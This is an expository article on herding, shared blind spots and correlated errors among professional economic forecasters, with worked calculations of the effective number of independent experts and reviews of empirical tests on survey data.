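# Herding and Shared Failure among Economists and Forecasters

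## What independent experts add and how they lose independence

Economic forecasters predict growth, inflation and unemployment. Those who publish their forecasts mostly work for banks, consulting firms, universities and public bodies. Many of them compete for the same clients, yet they often make the same mistake in the same quarter. This matters because people tend to treat agreement among rivals as a kind of proof. Ten experts who agree can supply ten times the evidence of one, or hardly any more than one, depending on how far their errors move together.

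Several surveys gather these forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which covers the US economy every quarter, began at the end of 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional arm of the US central bank, took it over in 1990. About 40 forecasters have answered each round since then, according to *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2026). The European Central Bank runs its own survey. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) explains that both surveys ask for probabilities as well as single figures and make their data public. A private firm, Blue Chip Economic Enterprises, has published averages of US forecasts since 1976. Economists call the average of a survey's forecasts for one quantity and one date the consensus forecast, even though the forecasters may disagree.

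Central banks set short-term interest rates, usually to keep inflation low and steady, and publish their own forecasts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. It also reviews its member countries' economies and warns them of risks, which it calls surveillance. Private forecasters read what these institutions publish, so an official view can influence the private estimates that one might use to check it.

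### Why an average beats its members

Averaging forecasts works because errors cancel. If one forecaster is half a point too high and another is half a point too low, their average is right. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed about two hundred works and called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts makes them more accurate. Simple averages often did as well as elaborate weighting schemes. He also listed a few exceptions, including a study in which one forecast was so much more precise than the others that combining it with them reduced accuracy.

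A short calculation shows how much the experts' errors should cancel when their forecasts are averaged. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_k be the errors of k experts, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose that each expert's errors average zero over time and have the same variance σ², so each expert's mean squared error is also σ². Suppose also that the errors of every pair of experts have the same correlation ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The error of the average forecast is then (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)/k.

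Squaring the sum in that expression produces two kinds of term. There are k squares, each with an expected value of σ². There are also k(k−1) products of one expert's error with another's, each with an expected value of ρσ². Adding them up and dividing by k² gives

mean squared error of the average = [kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ²] / k² = (σ²/k)(1 + (k−1)ρ).

If the experts' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the result is σ²/k. Averaging ten such experts cuts the mean squared error to a tenth, and its square root, the typical size of a miss, to about a third. For any ρ, the mean squared error can be written as σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/k). We can think of each expert's error as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². As k grows, averaging shrinks the private part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

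### The effective number of experts

How many fully independent experts would do as well as the correlated group? Independent experts numbering n have a mean squared error of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ).

As k grows without limit, n approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

If ten forecasters each predict next year's growth and typically miss by one percentage point, with an error correlation of 0.5, their effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Their average typically misses by 0.74 points, compared with 0.32 for ten independent forecasters. Adding ninety more of the same kind would raise the effective number only to 1.98 and reduce the typical miss to 0.71. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

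| Experts asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.16 | 1.95 | 1.11 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Two experts with an error correlation of 0.1 are worth exactly as much as ten with a correlation of 0.5.

The idea comes from the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler (1985), whose paper *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones and noted that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called this answer surprising. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) found the same limit, 1/ρ, for experts who state probabilities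 instead of point forecasts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, the psychologists Broomell and Budescu (2009) restated Clemen and Winkler's formula alongside Robin Hogarth's earlier finding that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding those with the best individual records.

Close agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the spread of the forecasts around their average reflects only the private parts of the errors. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and each forecaster typically misses by one point. The ten forecasts will typically lie about 0.3 points from their average, while the average will typically miss by 0.95. A reader who used the spread to measure the uncertainty would understate it by a factor of three. The reader could not detect this mistake from the forecasts alone, since ten very accurate and independent experts would produce the same tight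 cluster.

The assumption that every pair has the same correlation is false of real people, but Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula for the mean squared error still holds exactly for unequal experts if one averages over all possible panels of size k from the group and uses the average variance and the average covariance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the same formula to AI judges (language models used to grade the answers of other models), warns against treating the ceiling of 1/ρ as a general bound for every pattern of correlation. Suppose nine experts are exact copies of one another and the tenth is independent of them. The average correlation is 0.8, so the ceiling is 1.25, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.2 for the simple average. Yet someone who knew about the copying could count the nine as one expert, give the tenth equal weight and get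 the value of two independent experts.

Knowing which experts depend on which others can therefore help when combining their forecasts, but the benefit is hard to achieve in practice. Clemen reports that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly in comparative studies of forecasting methods, and that forecasters usually did better when they ignored the correlations in setting weights.

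The calculation also leaves out bias. If all the experts tend to overpredict growth by the same amount b, this adds b² to the mean squared error, regardless of the number of experts.

### Four sources of shared error

ρ is above zero for at least four reasons that the algebra doesn't show, and only some of them involve experts copying each other.

Imitation is the most familiar way experts lose independence. An expert sees what others have concluded and moves towards their view, because they may know something she does not. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives the example of 100 investors considering an emerging market. Twenty think the investment worthwhile, eighty do not, and nobody knows what the others think. If they pooled their assessments, they would stay out. But if a few of the twenty decide first, some of the eighty may see them invest, revise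 their own view and follow. Others may then follow them, until most of the hundred have made an investment that most of them had privately judged to be bad. Each investor has acted sensibly on what she could see, but the group has lost the followers' knowledge because their actions no longer reveal it.

Career incentives can pull published forecasts together even when forecasters learn nothing from each other. A forecaster may lose clients for being wrong alone, but has an excuse if others were wrong too. Herding here means moving one's published forecast towards the consensus and away from one's own best estimate. (Bikhchandani and Sharma use the word more broadly, for any investor who reverses a decision after learning what others have done.) Career incentives can also push forecasts apart. A little-known forecaster may gain more from one memorable success than from being roughly right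 every year, and so may practise anti-herding, which means moving the published forecast further from the consensus than her own best estimate warrants.

Herding does not always make the consensus forecast less accurate. If every forecaster moved her forecast part of the way towards the average of everyone's honest estimates, the average would stay the same and only the spread would shrink. The group would then look more certain than it was. Accuracy suffers when forecasters move towards last month's consensus or a few prominent voices, because old or narrow information then gets too much weight.

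Within an organisation, pressure to conform can become groupthink, in which members who value agreement suppress their doubts. Surveys of forecasters are poorly suited to detecting this because an institution with hundreds of economists may submit a single number, which does not show whether any of them had doubts.

The third source of dependence is common training, data and models, which can make experts' estimates correlated even if the experts never communicate. Broomell and Budescu model an expert as someone who adds up weighted cues, such as published statistics, with some random error. If two experts weight the cues identically, their estimates have a correlation of 1/(1+δ), where δ is the ratio of random noise to signal. When the noise is a quarter of the signal, the correlation is 0.8. If the experts become more careful, δ falls and their estimates become more correlated. Using different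 methods does not make the estimates much more independent if the cues themselves move together. If one economist uses only employment and another only industrial production, and neither makes random errors, their estimates will be exactly as correlated as the two statistics.

A small study that Broomell and Budescu describe comes close to this set-up. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many pages the magazine sold each year. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60, but this doesn't show that their errors were correlated, since two perfect forecasters would agree completely and make no errors. Correlated estimates become a problem when what the experts have in common is wrong or incomplete. Experts have a shared blind spot when many of them make a mistake because they use the same theory, data or assumptions,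 even though evidence against it was available.

A common shock is an event that no forecaster could have foreseen and that makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, such as an epidemic that breaks out after the survey has closed. Even forecasters who have different theories and work in complete isolation will all miss it, and their errors that year will be almost perfectly correlated. For users of the forecasts, the effect is the same as that of a blind spot, since a larger panel would not have helped. Unlike a blind spot, however, a common shock is no reason to think less of the experts, because none of them did anything wrong.

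### How to tell the causes apart

A high error correlation fits all four explanations, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them. Studies of financial markets encountered this problem early. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised empirical work on herding in those markets for interpreting clusters of similar trades as herd behaviour, when a common reaction to public announcements could have produced them. Bikhchandani and Sharma call such a common reaction "spurious" herding, as when interest rates rise, shares become less attractive, and many investors sell independently. They suggest removing the effect of public information and then looking for correlation in what remains, but doubt that researchers can learn much more without data on what investors expected.

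Economists who study forecasters have an advantage because surveys record expectations directly. But the surveys do not record whether those expectations are sincere, so each explanation needs its own kind of evidence.

Forecasters can only copy forecasts they have seen, so if imitation is at work, those who publish late should move towards those who published early by more than the news in between can justify. Forecasts that people submit simultaneously, without seeing one another's, should vary more. If career incentives matter, forecasters should say different things in public than they say anonymously, or those with much to lose should forecast differently from those with little. Identifying groupthink requires evidence from inside the organisation, such as minutes, internal memoranda and testimony from staff who had doubts. If forecasts still cluster when they are sealed and anonymous,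 neither copying nor concern for reputation is likely to be the main cause.

Blind spots and shocks are the hardest pair to separate, and often the pair that matters most. An error reflects a blind spot if information available on the day of the forecast pointed to a different answer. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2020) used a machine-learning algorithm and a large set of economic data to estimate the systematic part of the errors in survey forecasts. They found large distortions even among professionals, and purely unforeseeable shocks should not leave such a systematic pattern. They also found that all the groups of respondents gave too much weight to their own beliefs relative to other information, which counts against the view that forecasters go wrong mainly by following each other.

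A dissenter's correct forecast is weaker evidence than an algorithm's record over many years. When enough people publish forecasts, someone will have predicted almost any outcome, and a person who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. A correct warning is stronger evidence if its author gave reasons at the time, those reasons describe what later happened, and the author issued few false alarms.

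Timing also helps distinguish a shared surprise from a shared mistake. A war that drives up the price of oil may be a surprise in the quarter when it starts, and the forecasts for that quarter will all be wrong together. If the same forecasters then underpredict inflation for the next six quarters, when they already know about the higher oil price, the war alone doesn't explain the later errors. Either further surprises kept raising inflation, or the forecasters shared a mistaken idea of how such a price rise spreads through the economy.

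## How many independent opinions forty forecasters provide

The SPF's long record of individual forecasts lets researchers measure how far the errors of real experts move together. *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd* (2019) says that the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the survey. *The Accuracy of Individual and Group Forecasts* reports that the early respondents were economists, mostly from corporate business and finance, with others from consulting firms, government agencies, universities and research institutes. Turnover is high. Diebold and colleagues report that forecasters stay for 15 quarters on average, though one stayed for 125, more than 31 years.

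According to Liu and Vasnev's *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), the Philadelphia Fed sends out the questionnaire at the end of the first month of each quarter, after the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's output, and answers are due in the second month. Respondents forecast output, unemployment, industrial production, consumer prices and other measures for the current quarter and each of the next four. They also forecast averages for this year and next. Someone who answers in May therefore knows the first official output figure for January to March but still has to estimate April to June.

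### Error against group size

Diebold and colleagues studied how quickly the error of the average forecast falls as the panel grows, using forecasts of output growth and inflation from the end of 1968 to the middle of 2023. They measured inflation with the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. For each group size from 1 to 20, they picked that many forecasters at random in each quarter, averaged their errors, and calculated the mean squared error over the whole period. They repeated this 30,000 times for each size and plotted the result as a share of a single forecaster's mean squared error.

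For forecasts two quarters ahead, averaging five forecasters instead of relying on one reduces the mean squared error by 13% for growth and 28% for inflation. With fifteen, the reductions are 15% and 33%. Diebold and colleagues conclude that five to ten forecasters provide nearly all the benefit.

They then estimated the error correlation that makes the formula in the previous section match these curves. The table shows their estimates. The effective numbers for a panel of forty are calculated from those estimates and do not appear in the paper.

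| Quarters ahead | Growth: error correlation | Growth: effective number | Inflation: error correlation | Inflation: effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.801 | 1.24 | 0.580 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 1.18 | 0.644 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 1.18 | 0.650 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 1.20 | 0.630 | 1.56 |

When forecasting two quarters ahead, forty forecasters provide about 1.2 independent opinions on growth and about 1.5 on inflation. The correlation estimates for inflation are less precise, with standard errors of around 0.07, but even if the true correlation were two standard errors lower, at 0.51, the effective number would be only 1.9. The estimates for both growth and inflation count any bias the forecasters share as part of the correlation, because Diebold and colleagues do not subtract each forecaster's average error first.

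A single forecaster typically misses growth two quarters ahead by 4.6 percentage points at an annual rate, and the average of forty forecasters misses by 4.2. If the forty were equally accurate but independent, their average would miss by 0.7. For inflation, the three figures are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.3.

The finding that five to ten forecasters are enough is partly arithmetic. Diebold and colleagues prove that the gain from adding one more forecaster to a group of k is 2/(k(k+1)) times the gain from adding a second forecaster to the first. This ratio is 1.8% when k is 10, and it does not depend on the correlation. The correlation determines the total gain. Going from ten independent experts to forty would cut the mean squared error by three quarters, but for the SPF's growth forecasts it cuts the error by little more than 1%. Diebold and colleagues suggest that a smaller survey might be enough,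 but they point out that their curves are averages over all groups of a given size, so a particular group of five could be much better or worse than the curve implies.

Forecasters' errors are more correlated for growth than for inflation. Diebold and colleagues think this is because growth forecasters agree more closely, since simple extrapolations of recent growth are hard to beat, while inflation is complicated enough to justify many different models. But their estimates also allow another explanation, that growth is simply harder to predict. If we split the errors two quarters ahead into a shared and a private part, the shared part is typically 4.2 points for growth and 1.7 for inflation, and the private part is 1.8 points for growth and 1.2 for inflation. So growth forecasters differ from each other by more points than inflation forecasters do, and their errors are more correlated because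 the shared part is so large.

A large shared error also explains why the consensus doesn't beat most individual forecasters more often. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) found that the SPF average was more accurate than every individual in less than 2% of forecasts, and more accurate than most individuals in less than 70%. In its simulations, where estimates scattered around the true value, the average beat most individuals nearly every time. If forecasts range from 2% to 3% and growth turns out to be zero, everyone who forecast below the average, roughly half the panel, is more accurate than the average. The average can reliably beat most forecasters only if the outcome usually falls among their forecasts. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), a more extensive test on the same survey, likewise rejected the assumption that individual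 judgements scatter symmetrically around the truth.

### How much the pandemic contributed

Part of the correlation comes from common shocks, above all the pandemic of 2020. Diebold and colleagues do not report an estimate that excludes 2020, but a rough calculation indicates how much that year affects the result.

US output fell at an annual rate of about 30% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at a slightly higher rate in the third. Anyone who a year earlier had predicted ordinary growth of about 2% missed by more than 30 percentage points both times. The two squared errors total about 1,900. For forecasts four quarters ahead, a typical forecaster's squared errors total about 5,100 over all 219 quarters, so these two quarters account for more than a third. If we assume that everyone made the same error in those two quarters and remove them, the correlation falls from 0.83 to about 0.73,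 and the effective number of independent opinions in a forty-member panel rises from 1.2 to about 1.4.

The pandemic therefore makes the correlation look higher than it was in other years, but most of the correlation remains when the pandemic is excluded. Reia and Fontanari posted their paper in August 2020, too early for pandemic forecasts to have affected it much, and they already found that the consensus had only a modest advantage over its members. However, the calculation removes only the largest shock, and the rest of the sample contains others, such as the oil price rises of the 1970s.

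Diebold and colleagues also looked at ten forecasters who answered every survey from 2010 to 2019, a period without a US recession. They report only how far each variance and covariance lay from the median, so the level of the correlations in that decade is unknown. For growth, the covariance of every pair was within 10% of the median. No forecaster was much more independent than the others, so giving some more weight for their independence could hardly have helped.

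The inflation forecasts were more varied. One forecaster's errors had a below-median covariance with those of each of the nine others, 57% below it in one case. This forecaster was the most independent member of the panel but also the least accurate, with an error variance about three times the median. A low correlation with other people's errors is much less useful when a forecaster's own errors are that large.

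### Whether the shared errors were avoidable

If a consensus that was too high last quarter is likely to be too high again, adjusting for the last error could improve it. Liu and Vasnev tested a simple adjustment. If the average forecast was 2% and growth came in at 1%, they lower the next average forecast by half the difference, or half a percentage point.

They applied this adjustment to SPF forecasts from 1969 to 2025. With 2020 to 2022 left out, it reduced the typical miss one quarter ahead by about 15% for unemployment, output and industrial production. The estimates of Diebold and colleagues imply that averaging forty forecasters instead of picking one at random reduces the typical miss for growth by about 10%.

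The adjustment barely helped with consumer price inflation, where even the best fraction of the last error improved accuracy by only 3%. The gains also shrank at longer horizons, to between 1% and 3% at four quarters ahead, even with the fraction chosen in hindsight. Including 2020 to 2022 made the adjusted unemployment forecasts 16% worse than the originals, because the adjustment carried very large errors into quarters when conditions had already changed.

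A more basic problem is that forecasters don't know their last error when they answer. Someone who predicts July to September in May would need the outcome for April to June, which nobody has yet. Liu and Vasnev tried two substitutes. Using the panel's own estimate of the current quarter reduced the forecast error by 5% for unemployment and hardly at all for the other three variables. Using only past errors that forecasters could already have calculated from published data reduced it by at most 1% for unemployment and by practically nothing for the rest.

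This is roughly what one would expect if forecasters made good use of what they knew. Suppose an unexpected event in June reduces output until September. A panel's February forecast for April to June will be too high, and so will its May forecast for July to September. The two errors are correlated because the panel made both forecasts before the event. Forecasts made afterwards can take it into account, and the correlation disappears. The 15% improvement is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot, since most of it depends on information the forecasters could not have had.

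Forecasts of consumer prices after the pandemic are a partial exception. From 2022 to mid-2025, adding 40% of the last published error to the consensus forecast would have reduced the typical miss by 12%. But that fraction was apparent only afterwards, and a forecaster who had estimated it from past data, as Liu and Vasnev also tried, would have been 10% less accurate than the unadjusted consensus.

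Another line of research uses forecast revisions. If a panel makes full use of the news, the direction of its latest revision should not predict its next error. If the consensus falls by a point and outcomes then tend to be below the new consensus, it moved too little. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), whose work Liu and Vasnev cite, documented this slow adjustment in consensus forecasts and called it information rigidity. Readers of the survey can use a revision as soon as it is published, without waiting for the outcome.

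The consensus can adjust slowly even when each forecaster responds promptly and sensibly to her own evidence. Suppose everyone expects growth of 3%, but the economy has weakened and growth will be 1%. Each forecaster sees a different, unreliable sign of this. Some signs point to 0% and others to 2%, and on average they point to 1%. Because each forecaster knows her evidence is unreliable, she moves only halfway towards it. Across the panel the errors in the signs cancel out, and the consensus moves from 3% to 2%. It is still a point too high, although the forty forecasters together had enough information to get it right.

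Liu and Vasnev also cite Bordalo and colleagues (2020), who found that real forecasters typically overreact to news as individuals, even though their consensus underreacts. Each forecaster revises her forecast too much in response to the news she has seen, but the consensus still moves too little because nobody has seen all the news.

Some of the shared error looks avoidable, at least for a reader who can see all the forecasts together. How much of it a single forecaster could have avoided is harder to say. The failure of one simple adjustment does not settle this, because past errors are a small part of the available information. Bianchi and colleagues gave their algorithm far more data and found systematic mistakes.

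### Combining correlated forecasts

Economists knew about the correlation long before Diebold and colleagues measured it. Graham (1996), in *Is a Group of Economists Better than One?*, observed that individual economists were poor at predicting growth and that their forecasts were highly correlated, which reduces the information in a group. He also developed a way to combine forecasts that accounts for the correlation, which made near-term predictions of the direction of growth much more accurate. He concluded that economists predict turning points reasonably well when their forecasts are properly combined. Over longer horizons, the forecaster with the best past record did better than the combination.

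Graham's conclusion is compatible with an effective number of 1.2, because he asked about the direction of growth, and a panel can get this right while missing the size of the change by several points. The effective number also doesn't measure how good each forecaster is. If one forecaster is useful, forty who make the same errors are still useful, though not forty times as useful.

It is less clear that his method would help in general. In Clemen's review, weights based on estimated correlations usually did worse than a simple average, and newer evidence is similar. Liu and Vasnev took six regular SPF respondents and estimated the weights that would have minimised the past error of their combined unemployment forecast. On later data, these weights gave a mean squared error 3% higher than equal weights did. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (2026), König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues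 tested many ways to combine forecasts and reported null findings, including for approaches that earlier studies had supported.

One reason is that the weights have to be estimated. A panel of forty has 780 pairs of forecasters, and because forecasters stay for an average of 15 quarters, many pairs overlap for only a few surveys. If the true correlations are as similar as those of the ten growth forecasters in the 2010s, better weights would also bring little improvement.

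### Why agreement is a poor measure of uncertainty

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) distinguishes consensus, which is how closely different people's forecasts agree, from uncertainty, which is how unsure each person is about her own. Forty forecasters could all predict growth of 2% while each of them thought that anything from 0% to 4% was quite possible. Newspapers and investors nonetheless often treat a narrow range of forecasts as a sign that the outlook is fairly certain.

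The SPF estimates imply that individual forecasts of growth two quarters ahead typically lie 1.8 points from the panel's average, while the average itself typically misses the outcome by 4.2 points. For inflation the two figures are closer, at 1.2 and 1.7 points. The pandemic accounts for part of the gap in growth, but if we remove its two worst quarters from the four-quarter-ahead forecasts, as before, the spread is still only about 2.0 points, compared with a typical miss of 3.3.

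An exact identity connects the two quantities. In any quarter,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the consensus + average squared distance of the individuals from the consensus.

The last term, the spread, can be calculated on the day the survey comes out. Since the squared error of the consensus cannot be negative, the forecasters' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. If forecasts are typically two points away from their average, the forecasters must typically miss by at least two points, whatever happens. But the spread doesn't limit how large their errors can be. In late 2019, no growth forecast allowed for a pandemic, so that risk didn't add to the disagreement between forecasters.

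Past errors at the same horizon are a better guide to how wrong the consensus may be than the spread of forecasts is, though a few extreme quarters can dominate them. The probabilities that the SPF collects measure forecasters' own uncertainty directly, but they can all be wrong in the same way if everyone gives too little weight to the same risk.

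## Whether forecasters copy one another

Forecasters' errors could move together because forecasters copy each other, and economists have tested this idea many times. They have also modeled how career incentives can make published forecasts more alike or more different.

### Why being wrong together costs less

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may imitate other managers' investments and ignore important information of their own. Such imitation is wasteful for society but can be sensible for the manager. The same reasoning applies to forecasters.

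Suppose two forecasters predict, one after the other, whether there will be a recession, which is as likely as not. Half of all forecasters are skilled, but nobody, including the forecasters themselves, knows which half. All skilled forecasters see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. Each unskilled forecaster's evidence is no better than a separate coin toss. Clients later compare the two predictions with what happened. If they assume that both forecasters were honest, they can calculate how likely the second one is to be skilled.

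| Result | Chance that the second forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
| Only the second right | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
| Only the second wrong | 13% |

Being wrong alone is damaging because two skilled forecasters would have seen the same evidence and agreed. When both are wrong, clients can blame misleading evidence that would have fooled any skilled forecaster.

Suppose the first forecaster predicts a recession and the second one's evidence points the other way. She has no reason to think herself more skilled than her colleague, so she gives each of them an even chance of being right. If she dissents, clients will put her chance of being skilled at 53% if she proves right and 13% if she proves wrong, an average of 33%. If she agrees, the figures are 65% and 46%, an average of about 56%. If clients realise that she would have agreed whatever she saw, they learn nothing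 about her and keep their original estimate of 50%, which is still much better for her than 33%. With these numbers, she would dissent only if she were about 92% sure of being right. She therefore agrees, the public never learns of her evidence, and the two predictions together contain no more information than the first one alone.

Scharfstein and Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that this kind of herding requires skilled people to see similar evidence. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that its model produces herding without this assumption, except in special cases. The example above is one of these cases, because the two forecasters' evidence cancels out exactly. If skilled forecasters saw independent evidence, the second forecaster would lose nothing on average by dissenting. But if a recession had seemed slightly more likely than not from the start,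 she would side with the first forecaster even if skilled forecasters saw independent evidence. A recession would then be her own best guess, and being right is the surest way to look skilled, though to an outsider her agreement would look just like copying to avoid blame.

### Why standing out can pay

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, divide forecast users into two groups. Intensive users monitor forecasters' performance closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. To attract the occasional users, a forecaster has to beat everyone else at least once, which she cannot do by publishing the same number as they do.

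Suppose 100 forecasters all know that there is a 25% chance growth next year will be 1%, a 50% chance it will be 2% and a 25% chance it will be 3%. Those who get it right will share $100,000 of new business equally. If all of them publish 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting $1,000, so she can expect $500. If one switched to 1%, she would have a 25% chance of getting the full $100,000, so she could expect $25,000. Others would switch too, until 25 forecasters published 1%, 50 published 2% and 25 published 3%. Each could then expect $1,000, and nobody would gain by switching.

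All 100 forecasters in this example believe the same thing, yet their published forecasts are spread out exactly like the probabilities. Laster and colleagues derive this result for their model in general. The contest has distorted the individual forecasts, but their average, the consensus forecast, is still 2%.

In an earlier version of *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, Bennett, Geoum and Laster assume that employers pay forecasters both for accuracy and for the publicity of a correct forecast. In their model, the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus. Twenty years of Blue Chip forecasts supported the model. The consensus beat virtually every forecaster, yet many regularly strayed far from it, and the size of these departures varied by industry as the model predicts.

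Ottaviani and Sørensen later compared the two kinds of incentive in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), in which each forecaster also has some private information. In a winner-take-all contest, she exaggerates whatever her information adds to the common view, because this sets her apart from the crowd. If she mainly wants to seem well informed, and clients take her forecasts at face value, she moves them towards the common view. The same person might therefore herd or anti-herd depending on how her clients choose whom to trust.

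*Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) points out that forecasters are expected to answer some surveys regularly, which gives them another reason to stay near the consensus. A forecaster who has not redone her calculations since the last round may play safe with a figure close to the last consensus.

### The pull of last month's average

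Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, looked for imitation in the surveys of Consensus Economics, a British company that polls forecasters every month. Its panels predict growth for each calendar year 24 times, starting in January of the year before, so one can follow how each forecaster changes her mind. Gallo and colleagues used the forecasts for 1993 to 1996 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan to estimate this equation:

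new forecast = a + b₁ × (her own last forecast) + b₂ × (last month's average) + b₃ × (last month's spread) + remainder.

The remainder includes any news that has arrived since the last survey. If a forecaster ignores the others, b₂ should be zero. For 19 of the 31 British firms, b₂ was significantly positive. For one of these firms b₁ was 0.41 and b₂ was 0.57, so if its last forecast was 3% when the average was 2%, the main terms of the equation give a new forecast of about 2.4%. The firms that held most firmly to their own past forecasts showed no pull towards the average. Among the 17 American firms, b₁ was 0.85 and b₂ only 0.04, so an average one percentage point higher raised the next forecast by just 0.04 points. Gallo and colleagues nevertheless describe imitation in the United States as strong.

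They also warn that a group can converge on the wrong number. In December 1995, forecasts of US growth for that year ranged from 2.6% to 3.4%, and the first official figure was 2.1%. This is a poor example, however, because in January 1996 US statisticians adopted a new way of measuring growth that lowered the figures for recent years.

A positive b₂ is also consistent with honest forecasting, since a forecaster who moves towards last month's average may be learning from it. Researchers can't observe her own best estimate, so they have to infer from the outcomes whether she moved too far towards the average.

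### A test based on outcomes

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised such a test in *Who Herds?*, a study of analysts who forecast company earnings. The test assumes that an honest forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2% and a forecaster's best estimate is 3%. If she herds and publishes 2.5%, growth will probably exceed her forecast. If she anti-herds and publishes 3.5%, growth will probably fall short of it.

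The test statistic, S, is the average of two proportions:

S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that proved too high + share of forecasts below the consensus that proved too low).

An S of one half means that forecasters neither herd nor anti-herd. A lower value indicates herding and a higher one anti-herding. Suppose a forecaster has been above the consensus ten times and proved too high in seven, and has been below it ten times and proved too low in six. S is then (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65, which points to anti-herding. But with so few forecasts the standard error is 0.11, so this could easily be luck.

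Averaging the two proportions protects the test against common shocks. If an unexpected slump makes most forecasts too high, the first proportion rises and the second falls, so the changes tend to cancel out. Bernhardt and his co-authors found that earnings analysts anti-herd.

Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *House Price Forecasts in Times of Crisis*, applied the test to a *Wall Street Journal* survey that publishes each forecaster's name. They used 55 forecasters who answered every survey from August 2006 to December 2010, a period that includes the collapse of the US housing market. The forecasters predicted house prices and housing starts, the number of new homes builders begin. The last column of the table comes from adding up the paper's counts.

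| Forecast | Above consensus, proved too high | Below consensus, proved too low | S | All forecasts, proved too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, this year | 87% | 77% | 0.82 | 56% |
| House prices, next year | 75% | 62% | 0.68 | 58% |
| Housing starts, this year | 93% | 33% | 0.63 | 80% |
| Housing starts, next year | 76% | 29% | 0.53 | 74% |

S is above one half in every row and barely changes when each forecast is compared with the previous month's consensus instead. Pierdzioch and colleagues conclude that the forecasters deliberately placed their forecasts away from the consensus.

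Rülke and colleagues ran the test on a much larger set of about 227,000 growth forecasts for 45 countries from Consensus Economics. For the current year, S was significantly above one half in 20 countries and significantly below it in nine, including Argentina, Mexico, Turkey and Estonia. For the following year, the counts were 31 and five. Most departures from one half were small. For the current year, S was 0.55 in the United States, and even in Estonia, one of the clearest cases of herding, it was 0.43.

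The countries with herding were mostly emerging economies, but income per head did not explain the difference. S tended to be lower in years with banking, currency or debt crises, and in countries that had more such crises. Rülke and colleagues suggest that forecasters stay close to the consensus when the economy becomes hard to predict, because nobody blames them for an error that everyone made. Scharfstein and Stein's theory predicts this behavior.

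The link is weak, however. Crises account for only about 1% of the variation in S, and recession years had no significant effect. The test could also produce part of the link. If a crisis makes every forecast too high, all the forecasts above the consensus prove too high and none of those below it prove too low, so S is exactly one half whether or not forecasters herded. A severe common shock therefore lowers S to one half from the higher values usual in calm years. But it cannot push S below one half, and S did fall below one half in Russia during its crisis of 1998 and 1999, so some of the evidence for herding in crises cannot be explained this way.

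### How noise can look like copying

A more serious objection applies to most of these tests. Clements (2018) showed in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* that forecasters who never look at each other's work can appear to herd on one test and anti-herd on another.

Suppose everyone's evidence supports a growth forecast of 2%, which is also the consensus, but a quirk in one forecaster's model leads her to publish 2.6% in January. Growth is as likely to be above 2% as below it, so her forecast will probably prove too high. A test based on outcomes counts this as anti-herding. The quirk's effect averages zero over time, so it is likely to be smaller when she reruns the model with new data in February, and her forecast falls towards 2%. A test based on revisions counts this as herding because she moved towards the consensus.

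Clements uses "noise" to mean anything that makes forecasts differ without making them more accurate. Carelessness can produce it, but so can using different models, holding different beliefs about the economy's long-run growth rate, or giving too much weight to one's own information. Some forecasters may also aim high or low on purpose because their clients mind one kind of error more than the other. Private information that forecasters use well does not distort the test results as noise does, but Clements doubts that forecasters of a whole economy have much of it.

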